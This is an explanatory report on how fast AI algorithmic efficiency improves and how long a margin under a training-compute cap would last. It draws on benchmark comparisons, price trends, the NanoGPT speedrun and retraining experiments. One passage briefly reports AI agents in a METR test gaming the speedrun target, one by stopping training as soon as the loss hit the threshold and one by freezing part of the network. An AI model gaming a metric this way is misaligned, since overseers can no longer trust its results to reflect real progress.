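Errors in the compute estimates may matter more than any of this. The method picks the model with the least compute at each level, so it tends to select models whose compute has been underestimated. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200 times a year because the figures for a few models were wrong. Scher corrected the obvious errors, but smaller ones would bias the result in the same direction. Missing models can also distort the lines. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but there is no good public estimate of its training compute. Including it would have made the line at that level less steep.

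Scher's and Shah's forecasts were closer than their argument suggests. Both forecast how much training compute it would take by 29 September 2026 to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model that had needed about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP a year earlier. Scher's central forecast was a 20-fold reduction and Shah's was about 13-fold. At those rates, a tenfold reduction would take 0.77 and 0.91 years respectively, a difference of less than two months. Shah thought that this kind of comparison tends to overstate catch-up progress, but that an estimate of 3 times a year was too low.

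### Fitted lines and statistical models

Anson Ho, the first author of both the text-prediction study and the Rosetta Stone paper, reviewed all these estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026. Ho divides the methods into "lines on a graph" and "fancy statistics". A fitted line needs few assumptions about how compute relates to capability, but it is usually based on only a handful of points. A statistical model can use all the data at once, but its answer will be wrong if it assumes the wrong relationship between compute and capability.

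Scher thinks the Rosetta Stone researchers were wrong to prefer their statistical model, since it takes k from only twelve models while the direct check uses more. Shah replied that the number of models was a smaller problem than the unreliability of fitted lines, whose results vary enormously and depend on choices that shouldn't matter, such as where a band begins. Both criticisms are fair. The statistical model looks steadier partly because it applies a single k to every company, and its estimates vary widely again when k comes from one Llama family at a time.

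Not all recent statistical models give fast rates. Epoch AI also lists a 2025 estimate by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker of 3 times a year, or 2.1 years per tenfold, with an interval from 2 to 40 times a year. Their central estimate is almost the same as the one from text prediction.

### Differences between laboratories

In any given year, some laboratories have better methods than others, and this can bias either kind of estimate. Whitfill (2025) showed how in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, the source of the warning that true progress might be nine times slower. Whitfill was writing about the 2024 text-prediction study, not the Rosetta Stone paper or the MIRI post, which came later.

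The study's equation treats all laboratories alike. If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most data, the equation attributes some of the benefit of the methods to the data and underestimates the speed of progress. It could also overestimate the speed, if laboratories with excellent methods see no need for more data because they are already ahead of their competitors.

Whitfill measured the effect in a simulation that used the dates and amounts of data from the real study. The true rate in the simulation was a tenfold gain in data efficiency every 5.1 years. The estimate was 14 years when the correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of data was 0.5, and 2.5 years when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

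The factor of nine comes from a separate comparison of two estimates of β, the exponent that describes how much adding data helps. In a simplified version of the equation, the rate of progress is the yearly improvement in loss divided by β. The 2024 study estimated β at about 0.04. In experiments that keep the methods fixed, and so can't have this bias, β is about 0.37. If the experiments are right, the study's β is about nine times too small, and its rate of progress is about nine times too high.

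That is a logarithmic growth rate, so "nine times slower" means that each tenfold gain takes nine times as long. A tenfold gain would then take about twenty years instead of 2.2, and the yearly efficiency factor would fall from 2.8 to about 1.12. Whitfill calls the comparison a first pass, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study attributes the difference to the scale of the models in its data. The comparison also covers only data, while progress in training compute depends on model size as well.

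There is no good reason to apply the factor of nine to the benchmark studies. The main Rosetta Stone calculation takes k from models with the same methods, which is close to the remedy Whitfill recommends. The Rosetta Stone regression on compute and date lacks this safeguard. The MIRI estimate has a related weakness, because if a trend line starts with an inefficient laboratory and ends with an efficient one, the difference in their efficiency is included in the estimate of progress. Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are an extreme case, but milder cases are harder to notice and may be common.

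### Ho's best guess for 2026

Ho took these problems seriously and called Whitfill's objection potentially devastating, but still settled on the Epoch AI best guess quoted earlier. That guess is progress of 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, so a tenfold margin in compute equals one year of progress (0.6 to 3.3).

This estimate is a judgment, not a calculated result. It is higher than the 6 times a year in Ho's own paper partly because it is meant to cover post-training in full. Existing studies cover post-training only in part, since developers publish little about how much compute they use for it. The limited evidence suggests large gains. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from about ten times the training compute. Ho also lowers the estimate slightly to account for models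 tuned to benchmarks.

Comparing OpenAI's GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3 makes Ho uneasy about such a high rate. The models came out almost six years apart, so at 10 times a year, the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Better training data and methods that save more as training compute grows could each explain part of the difference, but Ho isn't sure that the two together are enough.

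One year is a reasonable central estimate from the benchmark evidence. It agrees with the most relevant row of the Rosetta Stone paper and with the median of that paper's direct check. It is slightly longer than the forecasts by Scher and Shah.

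## Falling prices for a fixed benchmark score

The steepest published declines are in the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score, which in the most extreme case fell 900-fold a year, or tenfold every four months. This is the price of running a trained model, whereas a compute cap limits only training. Better methods often reduce both this price and the compute needed for training, but they can also reduce one and raise the other.

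Prices are still tempting evidence because companies publish them, while most keep their training compute secret.

### Epoch AI's two studies

AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Epoch AI tracked the price per million tokens on six benchmarks covering knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and conversation. For each benchmark, it chose scores that had once been records. Then, much as Scher did with training compute, it fitted a line through the models that reached each score at a lower price than any earlier model.

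The price of a fixed benchmark score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. A tenfold fall takes about a year at the slowest rate, seven months at the median and four months at the fastest. The best-known result is for GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. The price of matching GPT-4 on it fell 40-fold a year, or tenfold about every 7.5 months. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 a small model called Phi 4 scored higher at $0.12 per million tokens.

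Some steps in these declines clearly have nothing to do with training. Mistral Large reached GPT-4's science score in February 2024 at $6 per million tokens, and Claude 3 Haiku reached it a week later at 50 cents. Training methods did not improve twelvefold in that week. OpenAI also cut the price of GPT-3 from $60 to $20 between November 2021 and September 2022. Epoch AI's data include this as a fall in the price of GPT-3's score on a general-knowledge test, but the model and its training compute were the same.

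Epoch AI's study left out reasoning models, which write so many more tokens that the price per token is misleading. Epoch AI later criticised the study for this omission in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), and said the results were probably also unusually sensitive to models tuned for benchmarks. It roughly estimated there that the price of a fixed score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

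*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises a larger study from September 2026, with results for five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost of a given score fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, which is 0.9 years per tenfold fall in price. In the main example, a score of 75 percent on GPQA Diamond cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 with a reasoning model from OpenAI, and 0.04 cents just under 18 months later with GPT-5.6 Luna.

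The price fell much faster in that example than it does on average. A 725-fold fall in 18 months is about 80-fold a year, or tenfold in a little over six months. Prices tend to fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a score. Roodman and Bye found that they fell at a rate of 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, so the time for a tenfold fall grew from about six months to a year and a half. They suggest that a company can charge extra until competitors catch up. If that is the reason, much of the early fall is a shrinking profit margin, and the later rate is a better guide to technical progress. But technical progress at old score levels might also slow, since models below a certain size probably cannot do the work at all.

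The rate of decline also varies widely between tasks. Costs fell 7-fold to 10-fold a year for games and 16-fold to 19-fold for mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they hardly changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

### Separating algorithms from competition and cheaper chips

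Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to find out how much of the decline comes from better algorithms. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, so a model that writes long answers counts as expensive even if each token is cheap. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. For each benchmark, they fitted this equation:

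log(price) = β0 + β1 × logit(score) + β2 × t

Here t is the date, and the logit stretches scores near 0 and 100 percent, where each extra point is harder to gain. The coefficient β2 is the trend in price among models with the same score. The main analysis drops any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one.

The price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics problems. The researchers summarise this as 5-fold to 10-fold a year, which means a tenfold fall takes 1.0 to 1.4 years. For programming they estimated a 4.7-fold fall a year, but with only 13 data points, the 90 percent interval runs from a price increase to a 32-fold fall.

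They then removed the effect of competition by keeping only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies offer the same open model, so none can charge much more than the cost of the chips. Finally, they adjusted for falling chip prices. The remaining price decline was about 3-fold a year, or 2.1 years per tenfold fall in the cost of running a model.

| Models and adjustments | Science questions: yearly fall | Years per tenfold fall in price | Mathematics: yearly fall | Years per tenfold fall in price |
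|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, filtered | 5.3 | 1.4 | 11.7 | 0.9 |
| Open models, filtered | 4.6 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| Open models, filtered, chip prices removed | 3.2 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Open models, unfiltered, chip prices removed | 0.85 (a rise) | none | 1.9 | 3.7 |

Keeping only open models makes little difference for science but more than halves the rate for mathematics. Competition may explain that gap, but open and closed models also differ in other ways. Open models trail the best closed ones by a few months to a year, and Gundlach and colleagues have to assume both improve at about the same pace. Companies running open models might also have accepted smaller profits over these months, or sold at a loss to win customers, and either would appear as better algorithms in their estimate. Still, an earlier post, *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, found that prices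 of open models fell more slowly and more evenly across levels of quality, as one would expect if competition caused part of the fall in closed-model prices.

Gundlach and colleagues make a small error when they adjust for chips. They multiply the yearly fall by 0.7 because, they say, the cost of a fixed amount of computation drops by 30 percent a year. But the title of their source refers to performance per dollar rising by about 30 percent. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation, the cost of a fixed amount falls by only 23 percent, so they should have divided by 1.3. After this correction, the price falls about 3.6-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.8 years.

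A second problem with the same step works in the opposite direction, because new chips may run models better than their raw speed suggests, for example by moving data faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, includes a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If hardware caused much of that difference, chips explain more of the fall in price and algorithms explain less.

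The filter matters more than either of these. Without it, prices of open models on the science questions fell only 1.2-fold a year, and after the adjustment for chips they rose. The filter steepens the trend because models from the first months of the data have few predecessors and are almost certain to pass, while later ones pass only if they are cheaper or better than what came before. Gundlach and colleagues defend the filter by arguing that buyers choose the cheapest model that is good enough, while many other models are built for speed or for tasks outside the benchmark. The best available methods also matter more than typical ones for a cap. But the estimate of 3-fold a year describes only the most successful models, and even for those the 90 percent intervals run from about 1.4-fold to 7.9-fold a year, or from 7.5 years to 1.1 years per tenfold fall in price.

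The rate also depends heavily on how good the models are. Before any adjustment, the price of the highest range of science scores fell 31-fold a year, and that of the lowest range fell 1.7-fold. Erol, El and colleagues (2025) found a similar spread between tasks in *Cost-of-Pass*, estimating a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one set of mathematics problems and a 3.2-fold fall on another. At those rates, a tenfold fall in price takes about nine months for the first set and two years for the second.

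### Running cost and training compute

Even a perfect version of this calculation would measure the computation needed to run a model, not to train it. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text, but the computation needed to write one token depends only on N. A developer can therefore make a model cheaper to run by making it smaller, and make up for the lost performance by training it on more text.

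Consider two hypothetical models with the same benchmark score. The older one has 100 billion parameters and is trained on 2 trillion tokens of text, which takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The newer one has 10 billion parameters and is trained on 40 trillion tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or twice as much compute. Because the newer model costs about a tenth as much to run per token, it would show up in a price study as a tenfold improvement, but a developer short of training compute would be worse off using its recipe.

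Companies with many users have good reason to make this trade, because they pay for training once but pay to run the model every time someone uses it. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another way to get a small, cheap model, and the price does not show how much compute went into the stronger model.

Reasoning models have the opposite effect, because a model that took little compute to train can be expensive to run. Scher's comparison of two Alibaba models shows rapid progress in training compute, but the newer model cost about eleven times as much to run, so it would be a step backwards in a price study.

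The philosopher Toby Ord has tried to estimate how much training extra running compute can replace. He used two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in running compute raised o1's score on a mathematics test from about 20 to 80 percent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Ord estimated that the larger gain would have taken 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thinks this is probably too pessimistic about reinforcement learning, because the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and methods have probably improved since. Reinforcement learning was also a small part of o1's training, so total training compute would have grown by much less than 10,000-fold. But even a much smaller ratio would give a developer under a cap a strong reason to spend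 more on running models.

Even without a cap, developers already get higher scores partly by building models that cost more to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the leading models rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, while the price of any given score fell. When they held the running price constant, scores on the science questions improved only about half as fast.

### From prices to a margin

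Converting a fall in running cost into a fall in training compute requires an assumption about how developers build their models. Gundlach and colleagues note that the number of parameters grows roughly with the square root of training compute, which holds if developers increase model size and the amount of training text together. A model that is three times cheaper to run would then be a third of the size and learn from a third as much text, so it would take a ninth of the compute to train. On that assumption, their 3-fold yearly fall in running cost becomes a 9-fold yearly fall in training compute, and a tenfold margin lasts about one year instead of 2.1.

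Under other assumptions, training compute might not have fallen at all. Developers could have lowered the running cost by training small models for longer, or the models could have learned to give shorter answers. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens in December 2025 to reach a FrontierMath score that had taken o4-mini about 43 million in April. The cost fell only threefold because each token had become more expensive, and these figures don't show which model took more compute to train.

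The 2.1 years from *The Price of Progress* should not count as independent support for the eight-month halving time, which also gives just over two years, because the two studies measured different things. For the same reason, someone can accept the 13-fold yearly fall in price and still think a tenfold margin lasts five years.

Once a permitted training run has produced a dangerous model, prices determine how many people can afford to use it and how many copies they can run. Epoch AI gives the example of a job that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it. If the price falls tenfold a year, the job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. A cap on training compute does not directly slow that fall.

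## The estimates of three and a half to five years: retraining small models with newer methods

All the estimates so far compare models that companies built for their own purposes, so they rest on assumptions about how size, data and methods relate. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of these assumptions could change the estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

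The alternative is to train models for the comparison, some with old methods and some with new ones, and count the operations. This is practical only with small models, but researchers know exactly what changed between runs. The results suggest slower progress than most of the estimates above, with a tenfold saving taking about three and a half to five years. They are the best evidence that a tenfold margin could last that long.

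### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It began in May 2024 with a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2. Everyone trains on the same web text, FineWeb, using eight H100 chips. The model in the main contest has about 124 million parameters. Each run is timed until the loss on held-out text falls to 3.28, which represents the same uncertainty as choosing the next token from about 27 equally likely options. Contestants can change almost anything else, including the network's design and the optimizer, the rule for adjusting the parameters during training.

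Karpathy's program took 45 minutes. According to *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), a better learning rate and a different way of encoding word positions cut the time to 31.4 minutes, and a new optimizer called Muon cut it to 24.9. By January 2025, the record was about three minutes. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, counted 77 records by March 2026, when the time was down to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup over Karpathy's program.

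Some of that speedup might come from keeping the chips busier or using less precise numbers, which shortens training without reducing FLOP. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a 2026 analysis by Hans Gundlach, who also led *The Price of Progress*, used the AI systems Claude and Codex to estimate how many operations each record took. The estimated operations fell almost in proportion to training time, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole contest.

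Faster computation mattered more before the contest, because Karpathy's 2024 program already used highly optimised software. METR cites Parker Whitfill's estimate that training on fixed hardware has become 707 times faster since the original GPT-2 of 2019. Whitfill estimates that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year, which is close to Gundlach's figure. Over seven years that comes to between 27-fold and 41-fold. The remaining factor of roughly 20 would come from faster computation, which does not use up any of a margin in FLOP.

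### From contest records to a yearly rate

Gundlach estimates that the operations needed fell by a factor of 1.61 a year, which gives 4.8 years per tenfold. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of dates. The contest cut operations roughly 30-fold in less than two years, which would be a tenfold saving about every 15 months. Gundlach instead spreads the saving over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, treating the contest as a repeat of the progress made since GPT-2.

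The longer period makes sense for the early records because contestants began with an old recipe and caught up by borrowing what other researchers had discovered since. METR classified the ideas behind each record and attributed a factor of 6.7 to ideas that contestants imported unchanged, 3.0 to ideas they adapted and only 1.6 to ideas they invented. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records.

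The later records allow a check that doesn't depend on this choice, because most of the borrowing was over by then. A follow-up by METR (2026) found that training time fell by 57 percent between January 2025 and April 2026. That is a factor of 1.96 a year, or 3.4 years for a tenfold saving. Progress was still uneven. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near three minutes until July 2025, then fell by a fifth in one quarter. Even at that pace, a tenfold saving would take 2.6 years.

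Another check suggests that 4.8 years may be too short. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran retraining experiments and found a total saving of less than 100-fold at small scales between 2012 and 2023. For 2019 to 2023, those experiments imply a saving of 2.85-fold, while the speedrun's average rate implies 6.77-fold. The lower figure is equivalent to 1.3 times a year, or 8.8 years per tenfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also estimates 1.3 times a year for core training methods since 2018, excluding data, long contexts and the transformer itself. Gundlach guesses that tuning to the contest explains some of the gap between the speedrun and the experiments, but also thinks the experiments probably missed some innovations.

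### Adding better data

The speedrun holds the training text fixed, so its rate leaves out any benefit from better data. Gundlach estimates that benefit from Karpathy's reproductions of GPT-2. OpenAI may have trained the original models on about 100 billion tokens, counting repeats. Karpathy's version of the smallest model matched the original's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, after fewer than 10 billion tokens of newer text. Including this tenfold reduction raises the total gain since 2019 from about 30-fold to about 300-fold, or 2.2 times a year, which is 2.9 years per tenfold.

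This is the fastest of the slow estimates, and its data component is uncertain. For the largest GPT-2 model, newer data reduced the compute needed by only a factor of three to four, and using that figure instead gives about 3.5 years. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many passes the original models made through their training text. Published claims range from 12 to 100, and Gundlach assumes ten, partly because much higher numbers lead to impossible results elsewhere in the calculation. The newer text may also happen to suit the HellaSwag benchmark.

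Gundlach doubts that most of the saving comes from higher-quality text. OpenAI could have saved a lot in 2019 just by collecting more text and repeating it less. Gundlach suspects that, for a fixed amount of text, better quality saved a factor of two to four. A developer under a cap benefits either way, but can make the saving from avoiding repeats only once.

Karpathy's cost figures give a rough check on the total. In a note that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted, Karpathy compares the $43,000 that it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019 with about $73 for a slightly better model in January 2026. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Some of the fall came from hardware, which Gundlach estimates became roughly ten times cheaper between 2019 and 2024. Removing that leaves a 60-fold reduction, or tenfold every 3.9 years. Part of the remaining reduction must come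 from better use of the chips, so the number of operations needed fell more slowly than that. This isn't fully independent evidence, because Karpathy took many of the improvements from the speedrun.

### Old and new recipes on old and new data

The speedrun never varies the data, so it can't separate the effect of data from the effect of methods. In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published an experiment that varies both.

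For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one openly published training recipe (a network design and its training settings) and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections run from OpenWebText, which consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which was filtered much more carefully from much larger scrapes of the web. Patel and Han then trained small models on combinations of recipe and collection, using between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. At each budget they tried different model sizes to find the best one, and they tuned the learning rates so that bad settings would not put old recipes at a disadvantage.

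Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. To turn scores into compute, they found the smallest budget with which a newer recipe or collection matched the score that an older one reached with a given budget. The saving is the ratio of the older budget to the newer one. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data saved a factor of 12.0 and six years of better recipes saved a factor of 3.7. The claim in the title of a 2025 essay, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, holds at least in this experiment.

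The 12.0-fold compute saving from better data and the 3.7-fold saving from better recipes can be multiplied if newer recipes help equally on any text. Suppose that a model's score rises by the same number of points each time its training compute doubles. Better data then raise the score as much as 3.6 doublings would, because 2^3.6 is about 12, and better recipes raise it as much as 1.9 doublings would. If the two gains are independent, a developer who uses both gains as much as from about 5.5 doublings. Adding doublings is the same as multiplying factors, so the combined saving is 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44-fold.

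Patel and Han tested this by training all 49 combinations of recipe and text at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. A formula that adds one effect for the recipe and one for the text accounted for 88 percent of the variation in scores, and the rest was a mixture of noise and real interaction between the two. A 44-fold saving over six years works out to 1.9-fold a year, and at that rate a tenfold saving takes 6 / log10(44.4) = 3.6 years.

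However, Patel and Han also compared the 2025 recipe on 2025 text directly with the 2019 recipe on 2019 text, and the saving was smaller than the product:

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Saving over six years | Yearly efficiency factor | Years per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe only | 3.7 | 1.24 | 10.6 |
| Data only | 12.0 | 1.51 | 5.6 |
| Both, by multiplying | 44 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Both, compared directly | 15 | 1.57 | 5.1 |

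One possible reason is that the savings shrink at smaller budgets. A model that is 44 times as efficient would match the old one's 10^19 FLOP result with about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, and the newer methods may help less at that budget. The independence test also used a single budget and one run per combination. The direct comparison is the better guide for a cap, since a developer would use new data and new methods together. Its error range is 1.49 to 1.65 times a year, or 4.6 to 5.8 years per tenfold gain, but Patel and Han think the true uncertainty is larger because they could tune only a few settings.

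The two studies also differ on how much methods alone have saved, with about 30-fold since GPT-2 in the speedrun, where the data is fixed, and 3.7-fold in Patel and Han. Contestants tune for one small model, one text and one target, while the published recipes have to work for much larger models. The contest also includes ideas that the recipes lack. The similar totals of 30-fold and 44-fold are therefore partly a coincidence and confirm each other less than they seem to.

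### Objections to the slow estimates

The obvious problem is that the largest runs in Patel and Han's experiment used a millionth of the compute that a cap of 10^25 FLOP would allow. They say their rate may be lower than others' because some improvements help mainly at larger scales or with longer texts.

Gundlach found that the speedrun's improvements saved only slightly more in a model with 124 million parameters than in one with 1.5 billion, which is some evidence against a large bias. But some methods clearly lose value with size. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen and Hall (2025) tested ten optimizers after carefully tuning each one. The best ones, which use whole matrices in their updates, were 1.4 times as fast as the standard method at 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. The same may be true of data filtering. Patel and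 Han suspect that large models can tolerate mediocre text, and that strict filtering leaves them too little to learn from.

But these checks cover only improvements already chosen because they worked in small models. A contest at one small size gives nobody a reason to submit a method that helps only in large ones. The evidence therefore suggests that the speedrun's improvements would not save much more at the scale of a cap, but there is little evidence about improvements the speedrun never included.

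Tuning to the contest makes progress look faster than it is, which if anything strengthens the case for a long-lasting margin. METR saw extreme examples when it let AI agents try to beat a record from March 2026. One agent's program stopped training as soon as the loss reached the target, and another froze part of the network just before the end. The contest's maintainer would have rejected both as too brittle. The maintainer would have accepted about 70 percent of the agents' ideas, but called such changes "less useful for helping out on other models". The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 both adopted Muon, so some of the speedrun's ideas do carry over to large models.

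A more serious objection is that both studies use only public methods. AI companies keep their best methods secret, and these may be far better. For example, the start-up Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the training compute. The saving ranges from about 21-fold on mathematics papers to 120-fold on computer science papers, partly because Magic chose its data for programming and AI research. Magic also found that many changes that improve tiny models do not improve big ones.

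A secret lead in methods affects the initial size of a margin more than the rate at which it shrinks. If the best private methods are always ten times as efficient as the public ones, both improve at the same rate. But a government that sets a tenfold margin using public methods would have no margin against the company with the best private methods. If the lead is growing, the public studies also underestimate how fast the margin shrinks.

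The speedrun's small workforce raises a similar doubt. METR estimates that contestants put in about 1,650 hours over two years, less than a year of full-time work for one person. Recent improvements took about 16 hours for each 1 percent. At that rate, a tenfold saving would take about 3,700 hours, which a large company could supply in weeks, although METR doubts that the rate would hold over so wide a range. This weakens the estimate of 3.4 years from the later records. It matters less for Gundlach's 4.8 years, because most of that saving came from ideas that the wider research community had spent years developing.

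Neither study includes post-training, and Patel and Han note that reinforcement learning has produced many of the gains of the last two years. If post-training added the equivalent of ten times the training compute over the same six years, Patel and Han's direct result would rise from 15-fold to 150-fold, and a tenfold saving would take 2.8 years instead of 5.1. The estimate that Ho cites suggests a post-training gain of about tenfold for early reasoning models on some benchmarks. This calculation is only an illustration, because post-training doesn't help equally with every task.

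Patel and Han's main caution is that much research on network design aims to stop large runs from failing, or to keep them within the limits of memory and communication between chips. Such work can be essential to progress and still save no compute in a small run that would have succeeded anyway. Gundlach makes the same point about faster attention and better ways of dividing work among chips.

This is a good reason not to treat 3.7-fold as the full value of six years of research on model design, but a weaker reason to expect a margin to run out sooner. In the worked example, developers can already train at 10^26 FLOP when the agreement begins, so a method that only makes runs of 10^27 FLOP possible does not bring the compute needed to train a dangerous model any closer to a cap of 10^25 FLOP.

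## Whether the gains depend on growing training compute

Some methods save little compute in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. This may be why experiments on small models show slower progress than comparisons of large models. It may also mean that part of the progress measured over the past decade came from using the same methods in ever larger runs. A compute cap would end that source of progress, because the largest permitted run would stay the same size.

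### Two ways for a scaling curve to move

A simple scaling curve relates the loss L to training compute C:

L − E = a / C^α

E is again the lowest possible loss, and a and α depend on the method. When both axes are logarithmic, the curve becomes a falling straight line with steepness α.

A method that only lowers a shifts the line sideways and saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. A method that raises α makes the line steeper, so it saves a larger proportion as runs get bigger. If such a method reduced the compute needed 2-fold in runs of 10^21 FLOP, and the saving doubled with each tenfold increase in compute, the reduction would be 4-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 32-fold at 10^25.

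Suppose researchers find this method when the largest training runs use 10^21 FLOP, then discover nothing else for four years while companies make their runs ten times bigger each year. Anyone comparing each year's best model with the old method would see the saving double every year and might report steady algorithmic progress of 2 times a year. If the runs had stayed at 10^21 FLOP, they would have seen a single 2-fold saving and no further progress.

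If a government sets a cap at 10^25 FLOP at the end of those four years, this method will reduce its margin little further. Its advisers will have estimated the dangerous level of compute using the methods then in use, so their estimate already includes the saving. Only methods that come into use after the cap is signed can reduce the margin.

### Old and new designs at different scales

Most of the evidence for this effect comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions that produced the 22,000-fold saving implied by the eight-month halving time. They began with ablations, experiments that replace one part of a modern system with an older version. They measured how much extra compute a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters needed to reach a fixed loss after each replacement.

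Most of the individual changes saved little compute. Newer learning-rate schedules saved less than 5 percent, a newer activation function (the formula that each unit of the network applies to its input) reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word positions reduced it by a factor of 1.44. The two largest savings, a factor of 1.87 each, came from moving a normalization step and from replacing an older optimizer with AdamW.

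Multiplying such savings together overstates the total. When the researchers put four older parts into one model, they expected it to need 3.43 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. They suggest that an old part performs worse in a new system than it did in its original one. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer, reduced compute by less than 10-fold at this scale. Adding other papers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, raises the total to about 60-fold.

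They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads text in order and carries a memory forward, at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. By contrast, the choice of optimizer and the improvements made to the Transformer after 2017 barely changed the slope.

The other change whose value grew with scale corrected how developers divided compute between larger models and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow together, and they trained a model called Chinchilla that way. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect from published scaling laws instead of running experiments. The two rules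 are about equally good at 10^20 FLOP, but the Chinchilla rule reduces the compute needed 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and nearly 10-fold at 2 × 10^23.

Finally, they extended the fitted lines to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, their figure for the leading models of 2025. That figure comes from a trend through many notable models and is far below the largest runs of 2026. At that scale, modern methods would be 21,400 times as efficient as the LSTM. The switch to a Transformer trained by Kaplan's rule accounts for a factor of 846, and the Chinchilla correction for a factor of nearly 10. Measured in orders of magnitude, the switch makes up 68 percent of the total gain, the correction 23 percent, and everything else they included 9 percent.

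### From total savings to years per tenfold

For 2012 to 2023, the same calculation gives a 6,930-fold gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with the 22,000-fold gain from the text-prediction study and conclude that the remaining gap is only 3.2-fold, which better data or many small innovations could explain.

The 22,000-fold saving covers only 2014 to 2023. Over eleven years, the same rate of 2.83 times a year would give about 93,000-fold, so the gap with the experiments is about 13-fold. Comparing yearly rates avoids the problem of unequal periods. At the experiments' rate of 2.23 times a year, a tenfold margin lasts 2.9 years, compared with 2.2 years at 2.83 times a year.

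The result at small scales depends even more on the choice of period. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, takes a 155-fold saving from the same experiments, with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. It spreads this saving over 2017 to 2025, so the compute needed halves about every 13 months, or falls tenfold every 3.7 years. However, the LSTM used as the starting point would have been available in 2012, and the list of innovations ends in 2023, so eleven years is a fairer span. Over eleven years, the saving grows 1.58 times a year, or tenfold every 5.0 years.

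| Scale of the comparison (FLOP) | Saving, 2012–2023 | Yearly efficiency factor | Years per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 13 | 1.26 | 10.0 |
| 10^18 | 155 | 1.58 | 5.0 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 6,930 | 2.23 | 2.9 |

The top row combines the measured 6.3-fold saving with the 2-fold saving that Gundlach and colleagues assume for mixture-of-experts designs. All three rows exclude gains from better data. In one passage, the researchers give a saving of only 20-fold at 10^18 FLOP, but that is hard to reconcile with their own experiments, in which the Transformer was already 26 times as efficient as the LSTM at a smaller scale.

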